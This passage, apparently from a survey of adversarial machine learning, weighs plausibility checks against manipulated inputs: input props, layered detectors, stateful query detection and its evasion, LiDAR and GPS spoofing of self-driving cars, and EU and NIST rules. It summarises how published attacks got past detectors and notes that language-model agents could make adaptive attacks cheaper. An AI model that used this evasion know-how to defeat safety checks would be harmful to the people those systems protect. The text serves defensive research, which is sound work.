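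In their example, Bob applies for a loan. He logs in to his bank through the lender's app instead of uploading a file that he could edit. The app fetches his statements, $X$, and runs the lender's model, $M$, on his phone. It sends the lender only the decision, $Y$, and a proof that $Y=M(X)$ and that $X$ came from an approved bank. Bob keeps his statements private, and the lender knows that he has not altered them.

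The app can prove the source with a trusted execution environment or a cryptographic protocol often called zkTLS. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. The app can prove the calculation by running the model in such an environment too, or by having several independent computers run it and agree on the result. Purely cryptographic proofs of the calculation are practical only for small models.

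Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted execution environments through side channels, which are indirect signals such as the time a calculation takes. Someone who extracted the signing key could certify false statements.

Juels and Koushanfar claim only that props limit what an attacker can do to the input, and they did not test any attacks. Bob can no longer search for small changes to the numbers that would turn a refusal into an approval, but he can still borrow money from a friend for a week before he applies, or show only the best of his three accounts. Because the model runs on his phone, he may be able to work out which genuine transactions would help him most. Running the model in a protected cloud service would keep it private.

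Juels and Koushanfar also let users filter their data first, for instance to remove an address. Bob could misuse this to remove a missed payment, so the lender should accept only filters it has approved.

### Removing the risk by design

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies can manage the risk of manipulated inputs without building a model that resists them. Such a model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train, and it is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

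They compare the costs in a simple model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy a robust model loses, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$, and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one makes errors on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If we leave out training costs, the two models are equally expensive when

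$$c_n(1-p)\,z = c_a\,p\,(A-z)$$

The left side is the damage from the extra errors the robust model makes on ordinary inputs, and the right side is the attack damage it prevents.

If an attack does no more damage than an ordinary error, this simplifies to $z=pA$. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy is above 94.05%. If a successful attack does ten times as much damage, the robust model is worthwhile down to about 86%. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the damage can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't return the money. The case against robust models therefore depends heavily on keeping attacks rare or limiting the damage they do.

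A company can design its AI service to make attacks harder. It can require a credit card or a cryptographic key before it answers a query, which makes every account more expensive. It can retrain the model regularly, so that an attack that took weeks to prepare may no longer work. It can also look for customers whose behaviour doesn't fit their stated purpose, such as a user in France who queries a translation service in many language pairs, none of them involving French.

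A company can estimate how common attacks are by auditing a random sample of its model's predictions. If experts check 300 predictions and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 1% of all predictions. This works only if the experts can recognise an attack. They will notice a stop sign that the model has labelled as a speed limit, but they have to contact the supposed client to recognise an invented invoice.

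For the Chinese tax system, Raff and colleagues recommend registering users in person and giving each one a cryptographic key to prove their identity. They also suggest fingerprints, but consider them a weaker option. The stolen photographs would have been useless without the key. However, honest users would have to travel to an office to register, and a thief could still steal a key.

Limiting what a single answer can trigger reduces $c_a$. A power company might require a person's approval before a forecast starts an extra plant, and operators can similarly limit what language-model agents can do. But a limit per account does little if accounts are cheap. *The Living Dead* (Wang, 2023) lists black-market prices for attacks on face recognition: $250 for a prepared phone, $300 for software and lessons, and $5 for each set of identity photographs. At these prices, an attacker who collected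 €500 per false identity would recover his costs with the second.

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight documented attacks and found that non-technical measures or conventional security would have largely dealt with most of them. In one case, researchers got malware past the antivirus program Cylance by adding pieces of harmless files to it. Raff and colleagues saw few alternatives to a robust model there, because the company has to deliver its program to every buyer, including attackers. They also recommend robust models for governments, banks and suppliers whose models many others use.

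The argument is weaker for manipulated inputs than the title of Raff and colleagues' paper suggests. Using their own judgement, they rated nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge, and called only two realistic reasons to build a robust model. Both involve manipulated inputs from attackers with little or partial knowledge. They expect these attacks to become more attractive as companies close off easier routes.

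Their advice does not rule out plausibility checks either. They recommend hand-written rules as one way to restrict when a model answers, provided the rules are hard to get around.

### Input checks in deployed products

Evtimov and colleagues agree that defenders should think about the whole system, and they tried to apply input sanitisation, a standard practice in software security. For instance, a web application removes certain characters from the text entered in a form so that a database does not execute them as commands. In the machine-learning products they examined, the methods for keeping out invalid inputs were less robust and more improvised than the models themselves.

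One reason is that nobody has defined a valid street scene as precisely as a grammar defines a valid database query. A car should ignore a road sign printed on a poster, but large image datasets do not label printed objects separately from real ones, so developers lack examples for training a poster detector. Evtimov and colleagues found a similar shortage in audio, where the standard dataset for detecting replayed speech had 18,000 recordings, compared with more than 65,000 in a dataset for recognising spoken commands. Even with good data, they expected such detectors to have the same weaknesses as other models.

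They describe their experience without giving error rates, and datasets have changed since 2020. But their observation fits the results for learned detectors in earlier sections. It also suggests that a company should not rely on its least tested model to protect its best one.

They still recommend putting checks around a model. An engineer can update a separate check within hours of a new attack, while replacing the model may disrupt other programs that rely on its outputs. They also noticed that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system, which supports blocking clients after several bad inputs. In video, physical attacks often worked in some frames and failed in others, so unstable predictions can be a warning sign.

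The weak point was often the code that combined several models. If the first model fails to stop an invalid input, the next one receives data it was never designed for.

### Whether layers add up

Defenders often hope to make up for weak checks by using several. If one check misses 10% of manipulated inputs and another also misses 10%, the two together miss

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

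Suppose two plausibility checks each miss 10% of manipulated inputs. If the checks are independent, 1% of manipulated inputs pass both (10% × 10%). But if 90% of the manipulated inputs that pass the first check also pass the second, 9% pass both, and the second check adds very little protection. A second check also increases false alarms. Two independent checks that each reject 5% of legitimate inputs together reject 9.75%.

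He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested how three detectors of altered CIFAR-10 photographs combine: a network that reads the pixels, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, and a density test that measures how unusual the values in the last hidden layer are. They designed images to pass one detector, then ran them through the other two.

| Images designed to pass | Pass the pixel network | Pass the inner-layer network | Pass the density test |
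|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density test | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density test added almost nothing against an attacker who had prepared for either network, but the networks caught about four in five images designed to fool only the density test.

He and colleagues then attacked all three detectors at once. The combined system rejects an image if any detector does, so they searched for images that kept the highest of the three scores below the threshold. One search therefore covered all three detectors, and it succeeded every time. The average change to an image rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, and remained invisible.

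They also evaded feature squeezing, which combines several ways of simplifying an input that are supposed to cover each other's weaknesses. On MNIST, the attack always succeeded, but it had to change the images by 4.76 on average, compared with 3.86 when the only defence was reducing the number of shades and 1.38 without a defence. The combination therefore gave some protection, since it more than tripled the change required. On CIFAR-10, the altered photographs got lower suspicion scores on average than the clean ones.

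A larger collection than three detectors or two squeezers might do better. *ATHENA* (2020) reports that two or three ways of transforming an image are rarely enough against every kind of attack, and proposes using many. It trains a separate classifier for each transformation and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. But an attacker who knows the classifiers can include them all in the search for a manipulated image, and under a majority vote needs to fool only slightly more than half of them.

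Layers protect better together when each requires something different from the attacker. Searching over pixels cannot produce a valid signature, and stealing a signing key does not make a false temperature agree with a thermometer elsewhere. To defeat both checks, an attacker has to steal the key and gain access to the second thermometer. The defender should therefore add up what each layer requires of the attacker instead of multiplying miss rates she measured on attacks aimed at neither layer.

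### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. It explicitly covers inputs designed to make a model err. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks, in proportion to the risk. A plausibility check can help with detection, but nothing in the article makes it sufficient.

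The duty does not cover every system in this section. A model that decides on consumer loans is generally high-risk, but a demand forecast probably isn't unless it serves as a safety component of the electricity supply. The Act's high-risk category for biometrics excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so a face check like the one in the Chinese tax system could fall outside it.

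Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025) is a voluntary guide to attacks and defences. For manipulated inputs, it highlights adversarial training, mathematical verification and randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over many noisy copies of an input. It notes that all three reduce accuracy or require more computation. It does not present input checks as a complete defence.

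Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) note in *FRAME* that NIST leaves system owners to decide which risks matter most. In their method, the owner describes the system and a particular attacker, such as a customer or an employee. The method then ranks attacks by how feasible they are in that setting, how often they have succeeded in published experiments and how much harm they would do.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers and operators to check and sanitise data and inputs. They must also design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and monitor those systems in use. A company that only checked its inputs would therefore not meet the standard, which is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

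## How much attackers know, and how much effort they spend

Critics of plausibility checks usually judge them by the best possible attack, from someone who knows the check, has a copy of it and has weeks to prepare. Many people who run such checks have never knowingly dealt with such an attacker. They judge the checks by the attacks they receive, which are spam, copied web pages and padded invoices from people who try something simple and move on if it fails.

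Carlini and Wagner showed with handwritten digits that a detector can catch nearly every altered image from an attacker who doesn't know about it, but none from an attacker who does. To tell which case applies, an operator has to know who attacks the system and whether those people would study a check that stopped them.

### Why engineers assume that attackers know the design

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) discusses open design, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that the security of a computer system should not rely on secrecy about how its protections work. Papernot argues that keeping a model secret helps little, because an insider can leak it, or someone who owns a device that contains it can reverse-engineer the software. An attacker who can only send inputs to the model can use its answers to train a substitute, a local model that makes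 similar predictions. Different models share many of their errors, so an input that fools the substitute will often fool the original.

Cryptographers keep only the key secret, and they can replace it quickly if it leaks. A secret threshold is a poor key because wrong guesses help the attacker find it. Suppose the power company rejects any temperature that differs from its own thermometer's reading by more than a secret tolerance between 0 and 10 degrees. An attacker who learns whether the company accepted each of his readings can halve the range of possible tolerances with every try, and after seven tries he knows the tolerance to within 0.1 degrees.

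Papernot discusses a similar case, a model that withholds its prediction when its confidence is low. He expects attackers to adapt to the confidence threshold but thinks it still makes attacks take more effort. Under the work factor, another of the ten principles, the defender should compare the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the attacker's resources. Attackers usually need less effort when the defender has to commit first and they can respond, as with most plausibility checks.

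### When a secret check still buys time

The seven tries take a few minutes if the attacker gets each answer at once, but a week if he gets one answer a day. Each rejected reading also gives the company a reason to investigate. Secrecy therefore helps most when answers are slow or vague, or when trying is risky.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes two systems of this kind. One is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A phisher who wants to find out whether the detector recognises his page has to subscribe to the security product, open the page and wait to see if it appears on a blocklist.

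Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, which look for automated scripts, fake or hijacked accounts, unusual behaviour, and finally forbidden content. The layer against automation stops anyone who sends many test posts in a short time. A spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer caught him. Facebook may ban him, remove the post, show him a puzzle or wait, and it may respond differently to the same post on another day.

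The checks can still be beaten, and a leak can suddenly end the advantage of secrecy. A defender who relies on a secret threshold should therefore change it from time to time and know how well the check would work if attackers knew it.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers from Meta and Norton, first looked for real attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Of the more than 1,600 reports it held in August 2022, a search for "evasion" found two, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" found six.

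They then examined a month of data from the phishing detector, a group of image classifiers that analyse a page's logos, input forms and general appearance. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that involved the 40 domains phishers imitated most. It classified 9,174 of them as uncertain and passed these to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of the uncertain cases until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were merely unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

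The 100 pages used simple tricks, sometimes several at once. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped something on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. A few pages had misspellings such as "Passwrd", which disrupt a search for login forms. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to confuse software that reads text in images. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) shows another real example, a page with Facebook's name in capitals and a different font, and reports that such simple changes can seriously weaken detectors that rely on logos.

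In their 2023 survey, Raff and colleagues also found only limited evidence of real attacks on models. Newer papers mostly repeat the 2022 finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites that finding to support the claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, and adds no new cases.

### What this evidence can't show

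The phishing sample consists of pages that made the detector uncertain. A page that fooled it completely would have received a confident wrong score and never reached the analysts, so the most effective attacks are the most likely to be missing from the sample. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, so they could have missed carefully calculated changes, which can be invisible. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses the 100 pages, points out that nobody without access to the commercial detector can confirm that the visible trick caused the detector's uncertainty, or that it was the only cause.

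Incident databases have a similar gap, because they contain only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to ask the attackers to be certain. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

A bigger problem is that the phishers used simple tricks when simple tricks worked. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a discussion in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why he should prioritize adversarial examples when more common attacks already got past detection. If a new check stopped the common attacks, some phishers would give up and others would try harder, but we can't tell from data collected before the check how many would do each.

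An evasion contest in 2021 shows what motivated people can do. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors. They didn't know how the detectors worked internally, but every query returned a phishing probability, which is more than a real phisher would learn. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Final rank | Queries |
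|---|---|
| 1 | 320 |
| 2 | 343 |
| 3 | 608 |
| 4 | 9,982 |

The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, relied on their knowledge of web pages and averaged only 32 queries per page. They waited until day 42 to send their last entry because the ranking rewarded low query counts and they wanted to see how the others did. One person working alone came third and had finished by day 12, so a skilled person needed less than two weeks to evade these detectors.

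I think checks against weak attackers can still be useful. Apruzzese and colleagues agree, and argue that such defences deserve more research because attackers with limited knowledge are the more common threat.

### Checks on sequences of queries

An attacker can search for a working input without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes, tests each result and continues from the best. If he has no copy of the model, he has to run these tests on the deployed model, and most of his queries will be near-copies of each other. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed storing past queries and looking for such near-copies.

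Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, made this fast enough for large services. Their system works in three steps:

1. It rounds every colour value in the image, which can lie between 0 and 255, to coarse steps of 50, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It writes the values in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows. The system turns each window into a hash, a short code that nobody can convert back, after mixing in a secret random number called a salt. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps 50 from one end as the image's fingerprint.
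3. It compares the fingerprint with all stored ones and flags the image if more than 25 of the 50 hashes match.

Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so the fingerprints of two near-copies mostly match, while those of two unrelated photographs have almost nothing in common. The check uses only the images, so it runs entirely before the model. The salt is a secret key that the operator can replace every day.

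Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. Successful attacks on an undefended model typically took between several hundred and tens of thousands of queries. Blacklight detected four of the five attacks after 2 to 7 queries on average, and the slower Boundary attack after 19 to 48. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images.

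The 2019 system flagged less than 2% of the queries in an attack on small photographs, because it cleared its memory after each alarm and relied on the operator to ban the account. An attacker with enough accounts still succeeded at least 78% of the time. Blacklight compares queries from all accounts, so opening a new account doesn't help. Blacklight deletes old fingerprints daily, so an attacker can wait for each deletion and then resume, but even the fastest attack would take about three years.

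### How attackers got past Blacklight

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that adapts to such systems. The attack first probes the detector to find how much random change makes two images count as different, then adds about that much change to its queries.

Lee, Fang and Chang repeated this attack in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, published in June 2026. Two versions of the attack succeeded against Blacklight on 35% and 55% of ImageNet images. The successful runs took about 23,000 and 41,000 queries, not many more than without a defence. Neither version succeeded on the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs.

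They also found a simpler attack, which spreads a few larger changes across the image so that most windows contain one. Li and colleagues had tried a similar idea and concluded that the changes would soon exceed the total an attacker was allowed to make. Developers of image detectors had been just as confident in their own defences after failing to break them.

A defender can respond by also flagging images that are less alike, but this causes more false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a broad class of these systems. Some honest users also send near-copies. For instance, a fixed security camera sends almost the same picture all day.

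### Adding the model's answers

Lee and colleagues try to tell the camera from the attacker by the model's outputs. Their system first collects similar queries, using coarser rounding and more randomness than Blacklight. It then examines the soft labels, the probabilities the model gives to each class. For benign pictures, the probability of a class should vary without a pattern. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, so the probabilities tend to drift. The system uses a standard statistical test for such dependence to decide whether to raise an alarm.

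The table shows how many of 100 ImageNet sequences each method flagged. Every sequence had 50 queries.

| Sequence | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned | Similarity and soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Random photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one photograph | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Another test mixed attack queries with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, an average of 6% of the queries the new system flagged were ordinary, compared with 42% for Blacklight with its default settings. The 6% is a share of flagged queries, so it would be higher if attacks were rarer than in the test.

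The new system is slower to react because it needs at least 15 similar queries before it can test for a pattern. On ImageNet, it took up to about 45 queries on average to identify an attack. The second step also needs the model's answers, so it can't run upstream of the model.

The developers claim that evasion now requires heavy noise, based on a test with the attack of Feng and colleagues. The attack needed about twice as much random change to get past the similarity step as to get past Blacklight, and it produced no adversarial example within 50,000 queries.

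This evidence is thin because it comes from two versions of one adaptive attack, tested on 20 images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the same attack had also failed against Blacklight. The tests covered only the similarity step, so nobody has yet tried to send queries whose probabilities show no drift.

### Attacks without a telltale sequence

An attacker who develops his input on a substitute model may send the real model only the finished version, so a defence that looks for near-identical queries has nothing to compare it with. Li and colleagues leave this problem to other defences, mainly training the protected model on adversarial examples made with other models. Lee and colleagues note that a good substitute needs similar training data and, for a large model, a lot of computation. Blocking repeated queries therefore adds to the attacker's work only if he doesn't already have a suitable model.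 Many companies build their products on models that anyone can download, and an attacker can use such a model as the substitute instead of training his own.

Attacks that need very few queries can also get through. Li and colleagues simulated attacks that finish within ten queries, and Blacklight caught between 31% and 100% of them, depending on the type of attack. Spreading queries across several accounts helps an attacker less if the system compares queries from all accounts. But the system has to delete old records at some point, so a patient attacker may avoid detection by spreading queries over months.

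Stateful detection looks for sequences of near-identical inputs, so it misses an attacker who guesses only once. A phisher who blurs a logo or a customer who sends a photograph of somebody else's car doesn't need to try many variations. If most real attackers are like them, as the phishing data suggest, stateful detection mainly stops a kind of attacker that operators rarely see. It also doesn't suit many sensor feeds. A thermometer that nobody has tampered with reports nearly the same value every minute, so near-copies aren't evidence of manipulation.

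### Whether AI makes adapting cheaper

Adaptive attacks take skilled labour, which has protected many checks. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported that three attack techniques its authors had developed got around seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate such work. Their argument rules out a fixed attack program that works against everything, but it is weaker against a language-model agent, which can read code, suggest a weakness, write an attack and revise it when it fails. Berlin considered it easy to calculate an adversarial example but laborious to build a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common feature. Much of that labor is programming, so agents could reduce the effort that has made such attacks unattractive to criminals.

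Agents would not make every part of an attack easier. The fourth-placed team in the phishing contest probably automated its search, which saved labour but took about 30 times as many queries as the winners needed. A limit on queries makes it harder to save labour this way, whether a person or an agent writes the attack. An agent also can't guess a signing key or reach a thermometer that isn't connected to anything it controls. Checks that rely on attackers lacking time or skill are therefore likely to lose value faster than checks that rely on them lacking access.

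A defender can run the same agents against her own check before she relies on it. But she has to settle on the design before attackers respond to it, and an attacker can come back a year later with a better agent.

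## Whether attackers can falsify all the evidence at once

A power grid operator can work out how many meters to secure because exact laws relate the meters' readings. A self-driving car also has several sources of evidence, including cameras, a laser scanner, satellite positioning and a speed sensor, but the rules that connect them are looser. For example, a pedestrian may be tall or short, and may stand still or run. Attackers also have easier access, because cameras, laser scanners and satellite receivers take in light or radio waves, which anyone nearby can send.

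### Fake cars made of laser returns

A self-driving car's laser scanner, or LiDAR, fires pulses in many directions and measures how long each one takes to come back. Each returning pulse gives the position of one point on the surface it hit. A detection model detects cars and other objects from these points and draws a box around each object. An attacker at the roadside can fire his own pulses at the scanner, which then records points where there is nothing. If the model detects a car from those false points, the self-driving car may brake hard at high speed.

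Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that about 60 fake lidar points were enough to make three detection models, including one from Baidu's self-driving platform Apollo, detect a nonexistent car most of the time. A real car five to eight metres ahead returns about 2,000 points, and their equipment could add at most 200. The models have learned to recognise cars from a few points because real cars return few when they are far away or partly hidden by other cars. But the models don't check whether a car with few points is actually distant or hidden. When Sun and colleagues moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars to an empty spot just in front of the scanner, the models still detected every one, and the result was the same with 100 distant cars.

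A real car at that spot could not return so few points. With nothing in front of it, the scanner would record its whole near side. A solid car also stops the pulses, so few of them could reach the road behind it. Sun and colleagues built a check called CARLO on these two rules. It divides the box around a detected car into small cells and calculates

$$f=\frac{\text{cells in the box that a pulse has crossed}}{\text{all cells in the box}}$$

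A pulse travels in a straight line, so every cell between the scanner and the point it hit must be empty. Pulses stop at the near side of a real car, which makes $f$ low, but most fly straight through the box around a fake one, which makes $f$ high. The values for real and fake cars did not overlap in the data Sun and colleagues used to calibrate the check. Calculating $f$ takes about a tenth of a second per car, so CARLO first counts the points behind the box and calculates $f$ only in doubtful cases.

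Without the check, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average. CARLO reduced this to 5.5%, and a redesigned model that makes better use of the scanner's viewpoint reduced it to 2.3%. Feature squeezing could not stop the attack without making the model worse at detecting real cars. At least 99.5% of the objects CARLO rejected were fake, but every test scene contained a fake car, so this share would be much lower on ordinary roads. The real cars CARLO rejected were all at least 40 metres away.

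Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about CARLO and tries to make the model draw a smaller box, which would contain less empty space. The attack failed, but the test was weak because the search could only shift and rotate the fake points as a group. The attacker's limited equipment is a better reason for confidence, since 200 points are too few to imitate the whole side of a nearby car. A device that could inject 2,000 well-placed points might satisfy both rules. Most of the tests added fake points to recorded scenes, and the experiments on a real scanner were only preliminary.

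Another check compares each detected object's position with the one predicted from its earlier movement. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports that the check found 91% of the fake cars. It leaves for future work attacks that keep up the illusion over several frames, which is what someone who knew about the check would try.

Both checks need the detection model's boxes, so they run after the model and can't protect it. They can protect the planning software that decides when to brake, because the boxes are part of that software's input.

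### Objects that don't move like their label

An attacker can also leave an object where it is and change its label. For example, a screen mounted on the back of a car can show a calculated pattern that makes the camera software of the car behind classify it as a person. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents a check for this called PercepGuard. It also runs after the detection model, which draws a box around each object in every frame. A small neural network predicts the type of object using only the position, height and width of its boxes over time. If the prediction differs from the label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. Five frames, about a sixth of a second of video, are enough.

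On recordings of real traffic, PercepGuard had a false alarm rate of 5% and caught nearly all patterns from attackers who did not know about it. Fully informed attackers also try to change the shape of the boxes. Against them, the detection rate was 86% to 99%, depending on the size of the pattern, and 42% when they could alter more than half of the picture.

Man and colleagues also gave the network the car's own speed and the object's speed relative to the car, which can reveal implausible motion, such as a person travelling just ahead of the car at 50 km/h. They tested this version in a driving simulator against informed attackers who could falsify the readings of different sensors.

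| Sensors the attacker falsifies | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and laser scanner | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, speed sensor and laser scanner | 72.7% |

The laser scanner, which supplies the relative speed, adds little because the camera already provides similar information, since an object's box grows in the picture as the object gets closer. The car's own speed is more useful evidence, and an attacker would have to get within a few centimetres of the speed sensor to falsify it. Part of the improvement from 86% to 99% may come from the change from real recordings to the simulator.

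Man and colleagues then recorded 45 attacks while driving with a screen or a projector, and PercepGuard caught 43 of them. In the two it missed, the cars were moving at about 3 km/h, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

Other researchers have found attacks that PercepGuard misses. It flagged only 4 of 400 scenes in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024). That attack shifted boxes slightly and did not try to change the label, so the object still moved roughly as its label suggested. In *FlyTrap* (2025), an adaptive attack on camera-based tracking reduced the detection rate to 2.8%, below the false alarm rate. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) presents a later check that examines the parts of an object, and reports that adaptive attackers need changes 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on tracking.

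*AD²* (2026) describes a check that works on the camera images themselves, so it can run before the driving model. A learned detector compares images from cameras with overlapping views and from successive moments. If someone alters the image files, the images may no longer match. But if someone puts a strangely shaped object on the road, the images will still match, because the object is really there and every camera will show it.

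### One object that two sensors miss

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) chose to alter an object's shape because they wanted a single change that would affect both a camera and a laser scanner. Many engineers had expected the combination of these sensors to stop manipulation. A sticker changes an object's colours but hardly affects the laser returns, so the scanner should still reveal the object.

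The researchers started with digital versions of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car. A program shifted points on each object's surface by about three centimetres on average to find a shape that neither the camera model nor the laser model would detect. The researchers tested the altered objects in 100 recorded street scenes in which the models always detected the unaltered ones. Both models missed the altered cone and bench every time and the toy car at least 91% of the time. Random dents of about the same size worked in only 8% of scenes, so the success depended on the calculated shape.

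The attack also worked with printed objects. In a miniature street, a real camera and scanner recorded a small printed cone, and the models missed it at 18 of 20 positions. In a simulator, a car running Apollo drove into the altered cone in all 100 runs, but stopped for an ordinary cone every time. Cao and colleagues did not try the complete attack on a real car. They also tested only systems that combine the two models' results with hand-written rules, not with a neural network.

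Either sensor could have revealed the cone, but both models relied on its shape, which the attacker had chosen. He didn't have to falsify any readings, because the camera and the scanner correctly recorded a real object. A rule that compares the readings with each other would have found nothing wrong. CARLO and PercepGuard would not have helped either, since they only examine objects that a model has detected. A check for anything solid in the lane, based on the raw laser points, might have done better.

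Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar or sensors that view the road from other positions. This could make the attack harder, but radar returns also depend on shape. The best defence they tried, smoothing the sensor data, still let 66% of attacks through, even though the attacks were not adapted to it.

Attackers can also exploit what one sensor does not measure. A single photograph shows the direction of a car but does not directly measure its distance. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes an attack that places fake laser points in the same line of sight as a real object. The camera shows something in that direction, so its picture matches the fake points even though their distance is wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, still treats attacks on combined sensors as an emerging threat.

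### How a car came to reject its true position

A self-driving car must determine its position to within centimetres. It usually combines satellite positioning, motion sensors and a comparison of its laser scans with a stored map. An attacker in a car behind can transmit false satellite signals, because civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin. The laser scans should then show that the satellite position is wrong.

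The software that combines these sources is usually a Kalman filter. It keeps a running estimate of the position, $x$, and of its own uncertainty, $P$. For each new reading $z$ with uncertainty $R$, it first runs a plausibility check. In one dimension, the reading passes if

$$\frac{(z-x)^2}{P+R}\le 3.84$$

Untampered readings exceed this limit about 5% of the time. If a reading passes, the filter moves its estimate towards that reading by the fraction $P/(P+R)$ of the difference between them. The less certain the estimate is, the larger the errors the filter accepts and the more weight it gives them.

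For example, suppose the filter and the satellite reading each have a typical error of 10 cm, so $P$ and $R$ are both 0.01 m². A false reading can be up to 28 cm off and still pass. The filter moves its estimate halfway to the reading, which makes the estimate wrong by up to 14 cm. The next laser position, which is correct, also passes and pulls the estimate back.

Now suppose the laser scans have matched the map badly for a while, so the filter's typical error has grown to 30 cm. It will accept a satellite reading that is 62 cm off and move its estimate nine tenths of the way there, which makes the estimate wrong by 56 cm. Accepting the reading also lowers the filter's estimate of its own error. Even if the laser positions return to their usual precision of 10 cm, the filter will reject any that are more than 27 cm from its estimate, which is now 56 cm from the true position.

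In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found this effect in Apollo's positioning software. They took a four-minute recording of a real drive and searched for the most harmful false signals in each ten-second stretch. In 76% of the stretches, even these signals could not produce the 0.9-metre error that would take a car off a local road. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 cm. So combining sensors usually helped, but in 14% of the real stretches the error exceeded two metres. It grew faster and faster until the filter rejected the laser positions as outliers. This happened mostly when the filter and the laser positions were both unusually uncertain.

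An attacker can wait for such a moment. Shen and colleagues tested this on six recordings, allowing up to two minutes for each attack. With the best settings for each recording, at least 97% of attacks would have taken the car off the road, and at least 91% would have taken it into the opposite lane. With settings the attacker had worked out beforehand, the average success rates were 84% and 81%. The tests used recorded sensor data, not a moving car.

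In this case the attacker could not change the laser positions. The attack worked because the filter relied on the satellite signal alone for a few seconds and then used the resulting estimate to check the laser positions. A grid operator who removes whichever reading fits worst takes a similar risk, since the remaining readings may be the false ones. A car that slowed down when two position sources kept disagreeing would be safer, but it would also sometimes slow down when nobody was attacking it.

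### Rules between the fields of a record

Tables of network traffic or credit records contain several kinds of data about the same event, and rules connect them. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) gives the example of network packets, which must follow the TCP/IP protocol. In a credit record, the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts, and the monthly payment on a loan follows from its amount, interest rate and duration.

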